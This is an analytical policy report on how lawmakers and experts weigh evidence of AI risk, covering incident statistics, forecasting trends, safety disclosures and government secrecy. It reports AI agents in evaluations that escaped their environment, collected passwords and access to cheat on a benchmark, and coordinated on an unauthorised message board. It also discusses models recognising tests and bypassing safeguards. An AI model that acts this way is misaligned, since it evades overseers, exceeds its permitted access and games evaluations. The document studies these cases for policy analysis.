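Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, reported that dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action within three days. Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. A senior House Democrat, speaking anonymously, said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong."

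In writing, lawmakers relied more on the incidents than on talk of extinction. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote that recent hacking by AI agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage such agents could do (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). Their letter mentioned evaluations only to say that industry-led ones were "not enough". They wanted a vote on their bill for a federal programme to assess AI systems. The next day, ten House members from both parties asked for action on "these warning shots before true catastrophes occur" (Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). OpenAI had called the break-in a "warning shot" three weeks earlier. President Trump, who dismissed the idea of AI destroying humanity as a hoax, named no evaluation either.

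Hawley chaired a Senate hearing on rogue AI on 30 September. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Hawley was unsure whether AI would lead to human extinction but deeply concerned about cyberattacks by AI agents, and that he listed recent attacks on government agencies. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and runs the AI Futures Project, predicted swarms of agents hundreds of times larger than the one that attacked Hugging Face. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the testing organisation Apollo Research, warned that models were getting better at recognising when someone was testing them. That is a reason to trust reassuring test results less. LaCasse mentions no specific capability evaluation in the testimony.

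Twenty-six House members, seven of them Republicans, launched the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus on 19 November. Smalley (2026) reports in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* that they cited the OpenAI break-in, similar incidents at Anthropic and polling on voters' concerns. They also state in a one-page summary that AI tools have "drastically reduced the technical skills required for offensive cyber operations". This is a claim about uplift, but the passages Smalley quotes do not mention any trial.

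Lawmakers had suitable tests to cite. In testimony to the House in June, Meserole (2026) had cited Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview and the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation of GPT-5.5's hacking abilities. OpenAI's first statement about the break-in also pointed to the institute's tests, in which models increasingly managed long, multi-step attacks. Lawmakers could have made a stronger argument by using the tests and the break-in together than by using either alone. They could have argued that the tests had shown an ability that then proved effective against a real company.

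### What an incident proves

An incident proves that something can happen. Before July, the warning that AI agents might attack a company they hadn't been told to attack was a forecast. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* calls the break-in the first publicly known case of its kind. As the law firm Lowenstein Sandler wrote, two disclosures in nine days "do not establish an industry pattern" but do establish that the risk is "no longer hypothetical".

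How much this adds to the case for extinction depends on which step of the argument it concerns. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, set out four steps:

1. Some AI systems become capable enough to be an existential danger.
2. Some of these have goals that conflict with people's goals.
3. Some of those seek power in order to achieve their goals.
4. People permanently lose control as a result.

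For the second step, Hadshar found strong evidence that AI systems exploit badly specified goals. In one case, an agent in a boat-racing game circled to collect points instead of finishing the race. For the third step, she found good theoretical arguments but no public example of an AI system seeking power for a goal its designers did not intend. She called the overall evidence "concerning but inconclusive".

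The break-in looks like a modest example of the third step. OpenAI reports that some agents abandoned their own tasks to collect access and passwords that might help the group. But they did this to cheat on a test, other agents refused to join in, and staff shut the activity down. The break-in therefore makes the second and third steps more credible but provides little evidence about the fourth.

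Estimating how often a kind of incident happens requires a count of the occasions on which it could have happened, as well as reports of the incidents themselves. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs for cases in which a model had reached the internet and broken into a real system. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents involving six runs, or about one run in 23,500. Four of the six runs came from the same scenario, so it is safer to base the rate on the three incidents. With so few, the 95% interval for that rate is wide, from about 1 in 230,000 runs to 1 in 16,000.

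That rate comes from an unusual situation. The models were doing a hacking exercise, they lacked the filters and monitoring of the versions on sale, and their instructions wrongly said that they had no internet access. Rep. Ted Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026) nevertheless cites both companies' incidents. Its title fits OpenAI's agents, which did escape, but Anthropic's used a connection that the testers had left open by mistake, and Anthropic found no deliberate attempt to escape.

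OpenAI's investigation shows that the agents' behavior depended heavily on the test conditions. Its models had never solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on a message board they had set up without permission. In a later test, giving the models the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses could reduce their tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

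A low rate can still mean many incidents if people use a model often enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model misbehaves in one run in 10,000 during testing and one in a million in ordinary use. If customers gave it five million comparable tasks a day, it would misbehave about five times a day.

Incident records also miss cases. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions, so a record based on victims' reports would have contained neither. Records can also include too much. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs an online monitor of AI incidents and hazards that has an entry for Coxon's resignation (OECD's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026)). Its entry for Anthropic's incidents, OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), is dated September,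 although the incidents took place between April and July. A monthly count of the monitor's entries would therefore partly measure when journalists wrote about AI.

The same caution applies to reassuring results. Of the three Anthropic models, only the newest stopped once it recognised that its target was real. Anthropic says this is consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but that it would need more tests to be confident. Each model faced a different scenario, which could explain the difference.

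### When an insider's opinion deserves weight

Hubinger's reply to Coxon contained two claims that deserve very different weight. His statement that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" is probably the most useful sentence in the exchange, because he was describing his own field at his own company, and the admission reflects badly on the company. His estimate of more than 10% is a judgement about the next ten years, and access to Anthropic's models helps with only part of it.

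People usually listen to insiders because they have private information, and Axios argued that it would be reckless to ignore people who see unreleased models. But Coxon disclosed little of what he had seen. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complains that Coxon offered no documents, specific examples or proposals for legislation. Coxon was more concrete in an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), where he said it was "just a daily fact" of the work that models know they are being tested. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, which is evidence against the most alarming reading of his post.

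Some experts' fears may not depend much on private information. Hadshar interviewed six researchers who worked on existential risk, and several said that what AI systems had done so far was a small part of why they were concerned. They gave more weight to theoretical arguments, which outsiders can read and judge. Hadshar conducted the interviews in 2023, before the break-in, and did not interview any sceptics.

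A good track record would be another reason to trust an expert. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, remembers hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that runaway self-improvement was only months away. One wrong prediction, recalled from memory, is weak evidence about insiders in general. A fairer test would collect all their dated predictions, including the correct ones. Meserole, for example, judged a forecast of AI agents' abilities, which Hobbhahn had co-written, to be "largely on point". That is a reason to take Hobbhahn's next forecast of test scores seriously. It is less of a reason to accept his prediction that future models may hide their goals, and nobody can build up a record of correct predictions about human extinction.

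The number of insiders' warnings matters less than it seems to. Fortune (2026) counts Coxon's resignation as at least the fifth notable safety-motivated departure or mass statement from the leading AI companies since 2023. One of the others was a letter that more than 1,100 employees signed in July. The people giving these warnings work or have worked at the same few companies and read the same research, so their opinions are not independent in the way that a thousand separate experiments would be.

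Conflicts of interest can lead experts to exaggerate the danger of AI or play it down. Critics say AI companies exaggerate it to make their products look powerful and to invite rules that suit large firms. Hawley accused their executives of wanting "to write all the regulations". But a company can warn about AI in general and still prefer light rules for itself. Gold and Wu (2026) report in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that OpenAI was the strongest supporter of Senate negotiations that Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups thought might let the industry police itself. People who play down the danger may also have money at stake, as Andreessen Horowitz does.

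Coxon left Anthropic two months before his shares vested, so he gave up money to speak. He still owns shares in OpenAI, which could rise in value if people think AI is powerful or fall if governments slow its development. Giving up the money is good evidence that he is sincere, but it doesn't show that he is right about 2030.

### From a trend to a date

A forecast based on a trend is easier to check than an opinion, because the forecaster has to state a starting point, a rate and an end point. AI forecasters most often cite the trend in time horizons. METR calculates a model's time horizon by fitting a curve that shows how the model's success rate falls as tasks, most of them in software, get longer. The horizon is the task length at which the curve passes 50%. In its 2025 study, METR found that the horizons of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that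 growth might have sped up in 2024.

To turn this into a date, a forecaster picks a target, such as a task that takes a person a month (about 167 working hours). If the horizon is now h, the target is H and each doubling takes d months, the wait is

d × log₂(H ÷ h).

OpenAI released o3, with its horizon of about 1.5 hours, in April 2025. Getting from 1.5 to 167 hours takes 6.8 doublings, and the date depends on how long each one takes:

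| Assumed doubling time | Wait from April 2025 | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Seven months | 48 months | April 2029 |
| Seven months at first, then 10% shorter each time | 36 months | April 2028 |
| Four months | 27 months | July 2027 |

The choice of doubling time shifts the forecast date by 21 months. An error in the starting point matters less. If o3's true horizon had been 45 minutes, reaching the target would take one more doubling, or four to seven months. Requiring a higher success rate adds more time than that. If the horizon at 80% success is a fifth of the horizon at 50%, reaching the target takes another 2.3 doublings, or 9 to 16 months.

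A forecaster who chooses the curve in the middle row is assuming runaway progress from the start, though this is easy to miss. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, infinitely many doublings fit into 70 months, and by early 2031 no task would be too long for AI.

Researchers can test these assumptions before the target date. A seven-month doubling time implies a horizon of about 11 hours by December 2026, and a four-month one implies 48 hours. A new measurement could help distinguish between the two rates if the test included enough long tasks.

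Even a correct forecast would give only the date when a model completes half of the month-long tasks like those in the test. METR found that models did worse on messier work. A prediction that AI will replace researchers or escape human control needs a further argument about what such a model could do outside the test.

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

If AI doubled the pace of AI research, and progress depended only on that pace, a seven-month doubling time would shrink to three and a half months. Forecasters therefore look closely for signs of such a speed-up.

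*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 10 November 2026) sharply shortened the project's forecasts. All its authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development substantially. Previously, even the author who expected it soonest gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They now give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company.

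A month earlier, Google DeepMind had reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (Decrypt, October 2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal index of model ability had risen at a steady rate, although one model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend. Google DeepMind attributed that score to more computing power and organisational investment.

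Both findings can be true, since one company may use AI better than another. They may also measure different things. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, AI could be making researchers much faster while the index keeps rising at its old pace. A steady index is still evidence against a runaway process at Google DeepMind in October.

*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, November 2026) reports an interview in which Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains. His remark seems to differ from the October report. He may have meant only that AI helps to build its successors, which the October figures also show, or the situation may have changed within weeks. For a policymaker, the October report deserves more weight than the interview because it gives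 measurements, though a company chooses which measurements to release.

The AI Futures Project's forecast has one advantage over the warnings that Marc Andreessen called untestable. Its main predictions are about the years before 2028, so readers will soon be able to check them.

### A dispute about what counts as evidence

The AI Futures Project's best-known work, the scenario *AI 2027*, is also the main target of *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation*, a critique posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers. Its author objects to three habits in arguments about the arrival of human-level AI:

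- **Telling stories.** A plausible chain of events can feel likely, but a writer can always invent another story with a different ending.
- **Building ad hoc models.** The author compares these to the forecasts that city politicians produce for a new railway, in which each side adjusts the passenger numbers until the result suits it.
- **Using evidence for one thing as evidence for another.** METR's tasks are mostly about software, where a computer can check the answers, so fast progress on them need not carry over to other work.

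The author concludes that existential risk from AI is an extraordinary claim that requires extraordinary evidence. The author also criticises the International AI Safety Report for suggesting, in its account of the evidence dilemma, that governments might act on limited evidence.

The third objection is the strongest, and it applies to many policy claims besides forecasts. But the author overstates it by writing that progress in coding is "in no way evidence" for progress elsewhere. Models have since improved quickly on the Remote Labor Index, which includes freelance projects outside software.

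In the best reply, a commenter accuses the author of using "evidence" in two senses. The author defines it as high-quality studies that have survived scrutiny, then treats anything less as no evidence at all. METR's measurements have limitations, but they should still shift a reader's view somewhat. The commenter also points out that leaving the law alone is a decision too, and may have no better evidence behind it. The author replies that without a minimum standard anything can count as evidence, including creationists' arguments for intelligent design, and that money spent on AI risk could go to causes with proven benefits.

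The commenter answers that a share that could return anything from 0% to 10% may be a better investment than one that will almost certainly return 1% to 2%. A third participant objects that people who compare many uncertain options tend to pick one whose benefits they have overestimated. The participant suggests a rough rule of dividing a cause's estimated benefit by 100 if the cause is ten times less certain than the alternative. The commenter accepts the principle and says only that a cause might still be the better choice after the discount.

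Discounting weak evidence makes more sense than excluding it, but when the risk is extinction, even a large discount may not decide whether to act. Dividing Hubinger's 10% by 100 leaves 0.1%, or eight million expected deaths in a population of eight billion. Someone could use the same arithmetic to justify almost any precaution against an imagined catastrophe, so the author is right to be wary of it. It helps to ask what a particular rule would cost and whether it would work.

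The two sides are closer on that question than they sound. The author supports several kinds of AI policy and is happy for governments to prepare for hypothetical AI threats as part of general emergency planning. The commenter suggests requiring outside audits of companies that train the largest models. Neither proposal depends on a particular forecast of when human-level AI will arrive.

Another commenter makes a more practical criticism of *AI 2027*. Its conclusions rest on its authors' intuitive judgements, which is a legitimate way to forecast, but the presentation does not make this clear enough. According to the commenter, a 34-minute video about the scenario, which cost $160,000 to make, does not mention that the conclusions rest on intuition. A legislator who watched the video could easily mistake an expert's guess for a measurement.

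## Evidence that outsiders cannot check

When Jacob Coxon warned that AI could kill everyone, he was asking the public to trust what he had seen inside two companies. Developers ask for similar trust when they publish a model's scores without the tests, and so do governments when they restrict a model without explaining why. Reporting laws such as SB 53 give officials some of the hidden material, but the public sees much less of it.

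### What system cards leave out

*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) is about claims that a powerful model is safe enough. Reporting that a model refuses 94% of harmful prompts only describes a result. A company makes a safety claim when it concludes that the safeguards are adequate or that the model is fit for release. Vishwarupe and colleagues distinguish five types of claim.

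| Type of claim | Example | What an outsider needs to check it | What developers usually leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | The model refuses 94% of harmful prompts | The prompts, the judging method, the scoring rules and the model's version | The prompts, the instructions to raters and the reason for the pass mark |
| Effect of safety training | Training cut toxic answers by 80% | The training settings, the original model and the software used for training and testing | Most of the software |
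| Red-team summary | Outside experts found no uplift above the threshold for weapons | The experts' procedure, the range of the tests, the threshold and the reason for it | The procedure and the reason for the threshold |
| Controllability | The model refuses 99% of attempts to get round its safeguards | The attempts, the scoring rules, the model's version and the principles it was trained on | The attempts and the scoring rules |
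| Overall risk | The model poses a low risk to critical infrastructure | The scope, method and scoring of the tests, and the testers' qualifications | A clear method and any testers from outside the company |

Red-team summaries matter most in the argument about biological weapons. A reader who learns that experts found no uplift above a company's threshold still doesn't know what the experts tried or where the company set the threshold. A high enough threshold would make the statement true of almost any model.

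According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, the most important claims about AI safety are often the hardest to check, whereas in most of machine learning researchers disclose more when a claim matters more. They rate an ordinary image-recognition result as highly reproducible because the code and test images are public, but they rate the reproducibility of a developer's conclusion about its model's risk to society as close to zero.

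The researchers based these ratings on their own judgement and give no counts to support phrases such as "almost never published". Reuel and colleagues did count missing details, but mostly in everyday benchmark results. Some omissions are also unavoidable, because the prompts an outsider would need to repeat a weapons test may be dangerous to publish. Companies also tend to leave out their reasons for choosing a threshold, which are much less likely to be dangerous.

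The Foundation Model Transparency Index is a broader audit that scores developers on how much they disclose. Vishwarupe and colleagues report that the average score in the 2025 edition was 40 out of 100. Six major developers, including OpenAI, Google and xAI, scored zero on disclosing information about their models. No major developer adequately disclosed how much its test questions overlapped with its training data, so readers could not tell how much of a high score came from memorised answers. Because the index measures openness, a developer with a dangerous model could get full marks by describing it thoroughly.

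### Results before and after safeguards

Even an accurate score can mislead readers who don't know which version of the model produced it. Suppose a model answers only 5% of a set of questions about making a toxin. It may be unable to answer the rest, or it may be able to but refuse. In the second case, anyone who gets round the safeguards or steals the model gains a dangerous tool.

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, therefore want developers to test each model twice, once without safeguards and once with them. The two results together suggest different decisions:

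| | With safeguards, the model refuses | With safeguards, the model often complies |
|---|---|---|
| Without safeguards, it shows no dangerous ability | It is probably safe to release, even for download | It may be safe to release, but the developer should fix the safeguards before building a stronger model |
| Without safeguards, it shows a dangerous ability | The developer may offer it as an online service, but not for download | The developer should strengthen the safeguards before any release |

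Their survey of developers, from early 2025, is now out of date, but it shows how much practice varied. OpenAI had reported results both with and without safeguards for its o1 model. Google had reported only results with safeguards for Gemini 1.5. Anthropic had tested a "low-refusal" version for weapons risks without specifying how often that version refused. Meta had written one sentence about weapons risks from Llama 3.1, saying it had "not detected a meaningful uplift", and did not specify which version it had tested.

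Testing a model both with and without its safeguards would not remove all the doubt. A developer may mix safety training with other training, so that someone would have to build a version without safeguards before it could be tested. People also keep finding new ways around safeguards, so a good result with them in place shows only that they held against the attacks the testers tried. Still, asking for both tests seems modest. Bowen and colleagues want companies to give both sets of results to approved government bodies, and a less detailed account to the public.

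### The restrictions of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards, and Mythos 5, for a few trusted organisations, had fewer. Three days later the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered the company not to give foreign nationals access to either version without a licence. Officials were worried that people could get round the safeguards limiting Fable 5's help with hacking. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both versions for everyone.

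Officials blamed the severity of the order on Anthropic's response. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official said the company had not taken the request to fix the problem seriously enough. Another official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. A White House official quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* called the restrictions "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

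Anthropic described the same day very differently. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Lutnick's letter gave no specific details of the concern, and officials had offered only verbal evidence. A source close to the company told Fox Business that officials had asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 within 90 minutes and that the company had never refused to fix anything. Anthropic also argued that other public models could already do what the bypass made possible. If true, this is a good argument about marginal risk, but it came from the company that was losing sales. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported Anthropic's position in an open letter.

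The public could not settle the dispute by reading Lutnick's letter, because the government does not publish such letters, as Just Security explains. Journalists at two news agencies saw copies and described them differently. Bloomberg reported in *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026) that Lutnick cited export control laws but gave no basis for the restrictions. Reuters reported in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* that he acted because officials feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries could deploy the models. Perhaps Lutnick named a danger that the law covers but gave no evidence for it, which would fit both accounts and Anthropic's complaint.

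Lutnick lifted the restrictions on 30 June. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman report that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for future models and to report malicious activity, and that Lutnick reserved the right to require a licence again. Anthropic had also strengthened Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that researchers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body inside the Commerce Department, had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought so highly of the old safeguards, it is unclear why the department had restricted the model because of them.

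In July members of Congress questioned Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau. S&P Global (2026) quotes him as saying the decision "was based on our evaluation of the risks". When asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said the assessment was done elsewhere in the department and named CAISI. So both sides relied on the same testers. The public would learn more from a CAISI report with dates, methods and results than from either side's account of CAISI's work.

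Critics had already called the decision arbitrary. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argued that it was "not based on any formal testing process or agreed-upon thresholds". Kessler's answer doesn't refute that, because officials can evaluate a risk without either. He also told Congress that letters like Lutnick's don't necessarily go through the multi-department review that a licence application would.

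The restrictions may have been justified, since officials sometimes have to act on a threat before they can describe it publicly. But officials could have disclosed some facts without helping an attacker, such as whether they had compared Fable 5 with other models and what Anthropic had to do to get the restrictions lifted.

Anthropic has proposed a common scale that could help with this, and is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies. It would score a bypass on how far it takes users beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attack would still need, and how easily other people could find it. A government could publish the scores and keep the bypass secret. The scale would apply to the companies drafting it, so someone else should review it.

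### A review process the public cannot read

Ten days before the restrictions, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up the classified test of models' cyber abilities. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are "covered". Agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order does not require them to tell the public anything.

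The order also told agencies to design a voluntary framework for reviewing models. Developers could give the government access to a covered model, under terms that include nondisclosure, for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing.

The White House says it finished the framework on 1 August, but has described its contents only in general terms. That month, Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, along with the names of the participating companies and the legal authority behind it. On 1 September the group sued four government bodies to enforce the request (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that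 even the range of models it covers was unclear. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about it.

This secrecy matters more if companies can't freely ignore the framework. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models if they don't follow the route in the executive order. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only". After what happened to Anthropic, a developer that treated it as optional would be taking a large risk.

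There are good reasons to keep parts of the framework secret. If the government published its test questions, developers could train models to pass, and a foreign government might learn which attacks American agencies fear most. Neither reason justifies keeping the framework's legal authority secret. Kessler said, "I think that's going to happen" when asked in July whether there would be public rules for the whole industry (Swift, 2026, *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*).

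### A confirmed finding with a secret method

On 2 December the NSA warned that AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that researchers at each company had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies did not name the algorithms, and they withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They had consulted the US government about what to disclose and when.

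Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had confirmed the finding on 3 December. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, The Record). Whitehouse had learned of it from his agency's American partner through classified channels, and it is unclear how much of the mathematics British experts checked themselves. But his agency has no AI model to sell, and its confirmation gives the public much better reason to believe the finding than they had to believe either side's story in June.

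Outsiders still cannot judge how urgent the problem is. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems in the first half of 2027 to post-quantum cryptography, newer standards that don't share the weaknesses. The NSA told operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their moves immediately. The British agency kept its existing end-of-2030 deadline for the highest-priority systems. A bank or hospital has to choose a date in that range without seeing the evidence, although all three say there is no immediate threat to the public.

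Partial disclosure also caused confusion. Two days before the NSA's warning, Anthropic published unrelated research on a theoretical attack on the newer standards, and the NSA did not say whether its warning concerned that research. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that a week of conflicting warnings unsettled markets.

Anthropic had been much more open in July, when its researchers used Claude Mythos Preview to find two other cryptographic attacks. One weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other targeted a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described both, since neither affected any system in use.

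A published method is not always easy to check. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that anyone could test the HAWK attack by running the code against a weaker version of the scheme and seeing whether it recovered the secret keys. The AES result was harder to check because it was a subtler improvement in speed. A computer-checked proof can help, but an expert still has to confirm that the theorem states what it was intended to state.

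In principle, the companies could have demonstrated the December finding without revealing the method, by recovering new keys that independent cryptographers had created. But this test would have revealed which algorithms were affected, and it would have worked only if the weaknesses were serious enough to break a key in practice.

### What secrecy protects and what it costs

Preventing misuse is the strongest reason for secrecy. A company that published a working attack, or the prompts that drew weapons advice from its model, could cause the harm its testers were trying to prevent. This reason should weaken for the cryptographic weaknesses as organisations replace the affected systems, but questions about making a pathogen will probably stay dangerous for much longer.

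Protecting trade secrets is a reasonable ground for withholding training methods, which competitors could copy, but a poor one for withholding a test's error margin or the reason for a threshold.

Of the reasons for withholding evidence, national security is the hardest for outsiders to assess. An official can cite it to protect a source or to hide a weak argument, and the public cannot tell which. A judge or a congressional committee with access to the classified material may be able to.

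Evidence that outsiders cannot check harms public debate partly because whoever holds it decides which parts others hear. Senators who accepted Dario Amodei's offer of a private briefing in 2023 could learn more about Anthropic's biology study, but a scientist who wasn't briefed could not point out a flaw in it.

Rodriguez and colleagues could reinterpret the laboratory trial of novices only because they had access to the participants' notebooks. If a government had run the same trial and classified the notebooks, officials might still believe that a lack of hands-on skill was the main obstacle.

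### Three levels of disclosure

Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a middle course for research papers submitted to NeurIPS. Authors would list each safety claim, describe the version of the model and the conditions they tested, and assign the claim to one of three levels:

1. Public. The authors release the prompts, code, scoring rules and anything else needed to repeat the test. This is the default, and the claim can be as strong as the results support.
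2. Controlled. Releasing the material would be dangerous, so independent reviewers examine it in confidence. The public gets a summary and a statement from the reviewers on whether the evidence is adequate. The authors can still make a strong claim, with qualifications.
3. Claim-restricted. The authors cannot show the material even to confidential reviewers. They may mention the result as background, but may not use it to argue that a model is below a danger threshold or ready for release.

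In a hypothetical case, a developer claims that its model stayed below a weapons threshold on 2,400 internal prompts, which reviewers would examine in confidence. The developer also reports refusals on a public set of prompts, which anyone can check. Finally, it says that 90 days of monitoring suggested no growing problem, but it shows nobody the records, so the monitoring could not count as a reason to release the model.

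The third level is the best idea in the proposal because it lets companies keep material secret but makes them give up the strong conclusion that depends on it. A company then has to choose between protecting the material and claiming that its model is safe.

The controlled level would begin as a pilot with at most five papers a cycle. A panel of five to seven academics and staff of government testing institutes would review the evidence for the most sensitive claims. Members would serve fixed three-year terms and would not review papers by anyone they had worked with in the previous five years. Vishwarupe and colleagues admit that few people are qualified and that some have ties to the companies they would be reviewing. The five-year rule would exclude many of the people who know most about the tests.

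They also consider the objection that AI companies don't need a conference's approval to influence governments, and reply that companies submit their most significant technical work to NeurIPS because peer review gives it legitimacy. That is true of some research, but the documents used in the main policy arguments have been system cards, testimony and company announcements, none of which need a conference's approval. OpenAI could have published its o3 card unchanged under this proposal. Similar levels would apply to those documents only if legislators wrote them into law.

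The same levels are useful for judging what governments disclose. The British confirmation of the cryptographic weaknesses resembles the controlled level, because people with access to secret information made a limited public statement about it. Lutnick's restrictions resemble the claim-restricted level, except that the government used the undisclosed evidence to justify a major decision. A government facing an emergency may have to act on a claim that nobody can check, which a conference could reject. The government could still promise to submit the evidence to independent reviewers within a fixed time.

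### Government testing institutes

Government institutes are well suited to controlled review because they can handle classified information and don't sell AI models. In the United States, CAISI tests models before release when companies agree. Anthropic and OpenAI have given it access since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute, a think tank that favours this arrangement over new legal powers.

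Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 with a technical report and its own risk assessment. The UK AI Security Institute published an evaluation of the model's cyber abilities, which gave policymakers an assessment from testers who did not work for the company. Even so, Vishwarupe and colleagues point out that important parts of Anthropic's risk report remained blacked out and that outsiders could not reproduce the main safety results. They consider Anthropic's disclosure the most cooperative at the time, so other releases gave outsiders even less information.

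Naming the model was an improvement on 2024, when the institute published results for four leading models without identifying them, so readers could not tell which product a result described. Bowen and colleagues also found that government and independent testers had mostly examined models with their safeguards on, perhaps because companies had not given them any other version. An institute that depends on companies' permission can test only what they provide, and it may hesitate to publish a result that could lead a company to withhold its next model.

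CAISI has a further difficulty because it belongs to the department that restricted Fable 5. Publishing a favourable evaluation may embarrass the department, and critics may suspect political pressure behind an unfavourable one. A legal duty to publish at least a summary of each evaluation on a fixed timetable would leave the department less room to choose which results the public sees.

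## How scientific assessments report uncertainty to policymakers

Studies give different answers on whether AI helps novices make biological weapons. Anthropic's planning trial is worrying, while the laboratory trial of novices looks reassuring but has a wide margin of error. A single paper mostly reports its own data, whereas an assessment body gathers the research on a question, works out where experts agree and disagree, and tells policymakers how sure they can be of each conclusion.

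Two international groups now assess AI: the one that writes the International AI Safety Report and a scientific panel at the United Nations. Both describe uncertainty mostly in ordinary English, whereas the UN's climate scientists use a fixed vocabulary linked to numerical probabilities.

### How experts wrote the International AI Safety Report

Governments commissioned the series at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in 2023. The second edition appeared in February 2026 and covers evidence up to December 2025. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a think tank's summary, reports that the edition has 220 pages and 1,451 references.

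More than 30 people wrote the International AI Safety Report under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and over 100 experts contributed in all. Outside specialists commented on early drafts. A full draft then went to an international advisory panel, a group of senior researchers, and reviewers from civil society and from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The writers decided which comments to accept. The advisory panel gave only technical feedback. The report makes no specific policy recommendations.

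Bengio and colleagues describe the advisers as nominees of "over 30 countries and international organisations". BISI misreported this as more than 30 countries plus the European Union, the OECD and the UN. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) lists 29 countries and those three organisations. The list includes China but not the United States, whose companies develop many of the leading models.

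The writing group included people who disagree about policy. Sayash Kapoor helped devise the marginal-risk framework that opponents of SB 1047 cited, and Stephen Casper argued for laws that produce evidence. A sentence that both can accept should be more credible than one from either alone. But readers can't assume that both accepted any given sentence, because the report carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of any individual writer, or even of Bengio.

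The 2026 edition covers only "emerging risks", which arise from the most capable models. The first edition, from January 2025, also covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. Bengio and colleagues dropped these topics to make the analysis more useful and to avoid duplicating the UN panel's work, so readers can't infer from the omission how serious the experts think they are.

### A firm finding and a weak one

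Bengio and colleagues state as fact that people are misusing AI to produce content for scams, fraud and blackmail. They call the occurrence of these harms "well-documented", but say that systematic data on how common and severe they are "remains limited". A legislator can cite this finding to show that AI-assisted fraud is real, but not that it is growing faster than other fraud.

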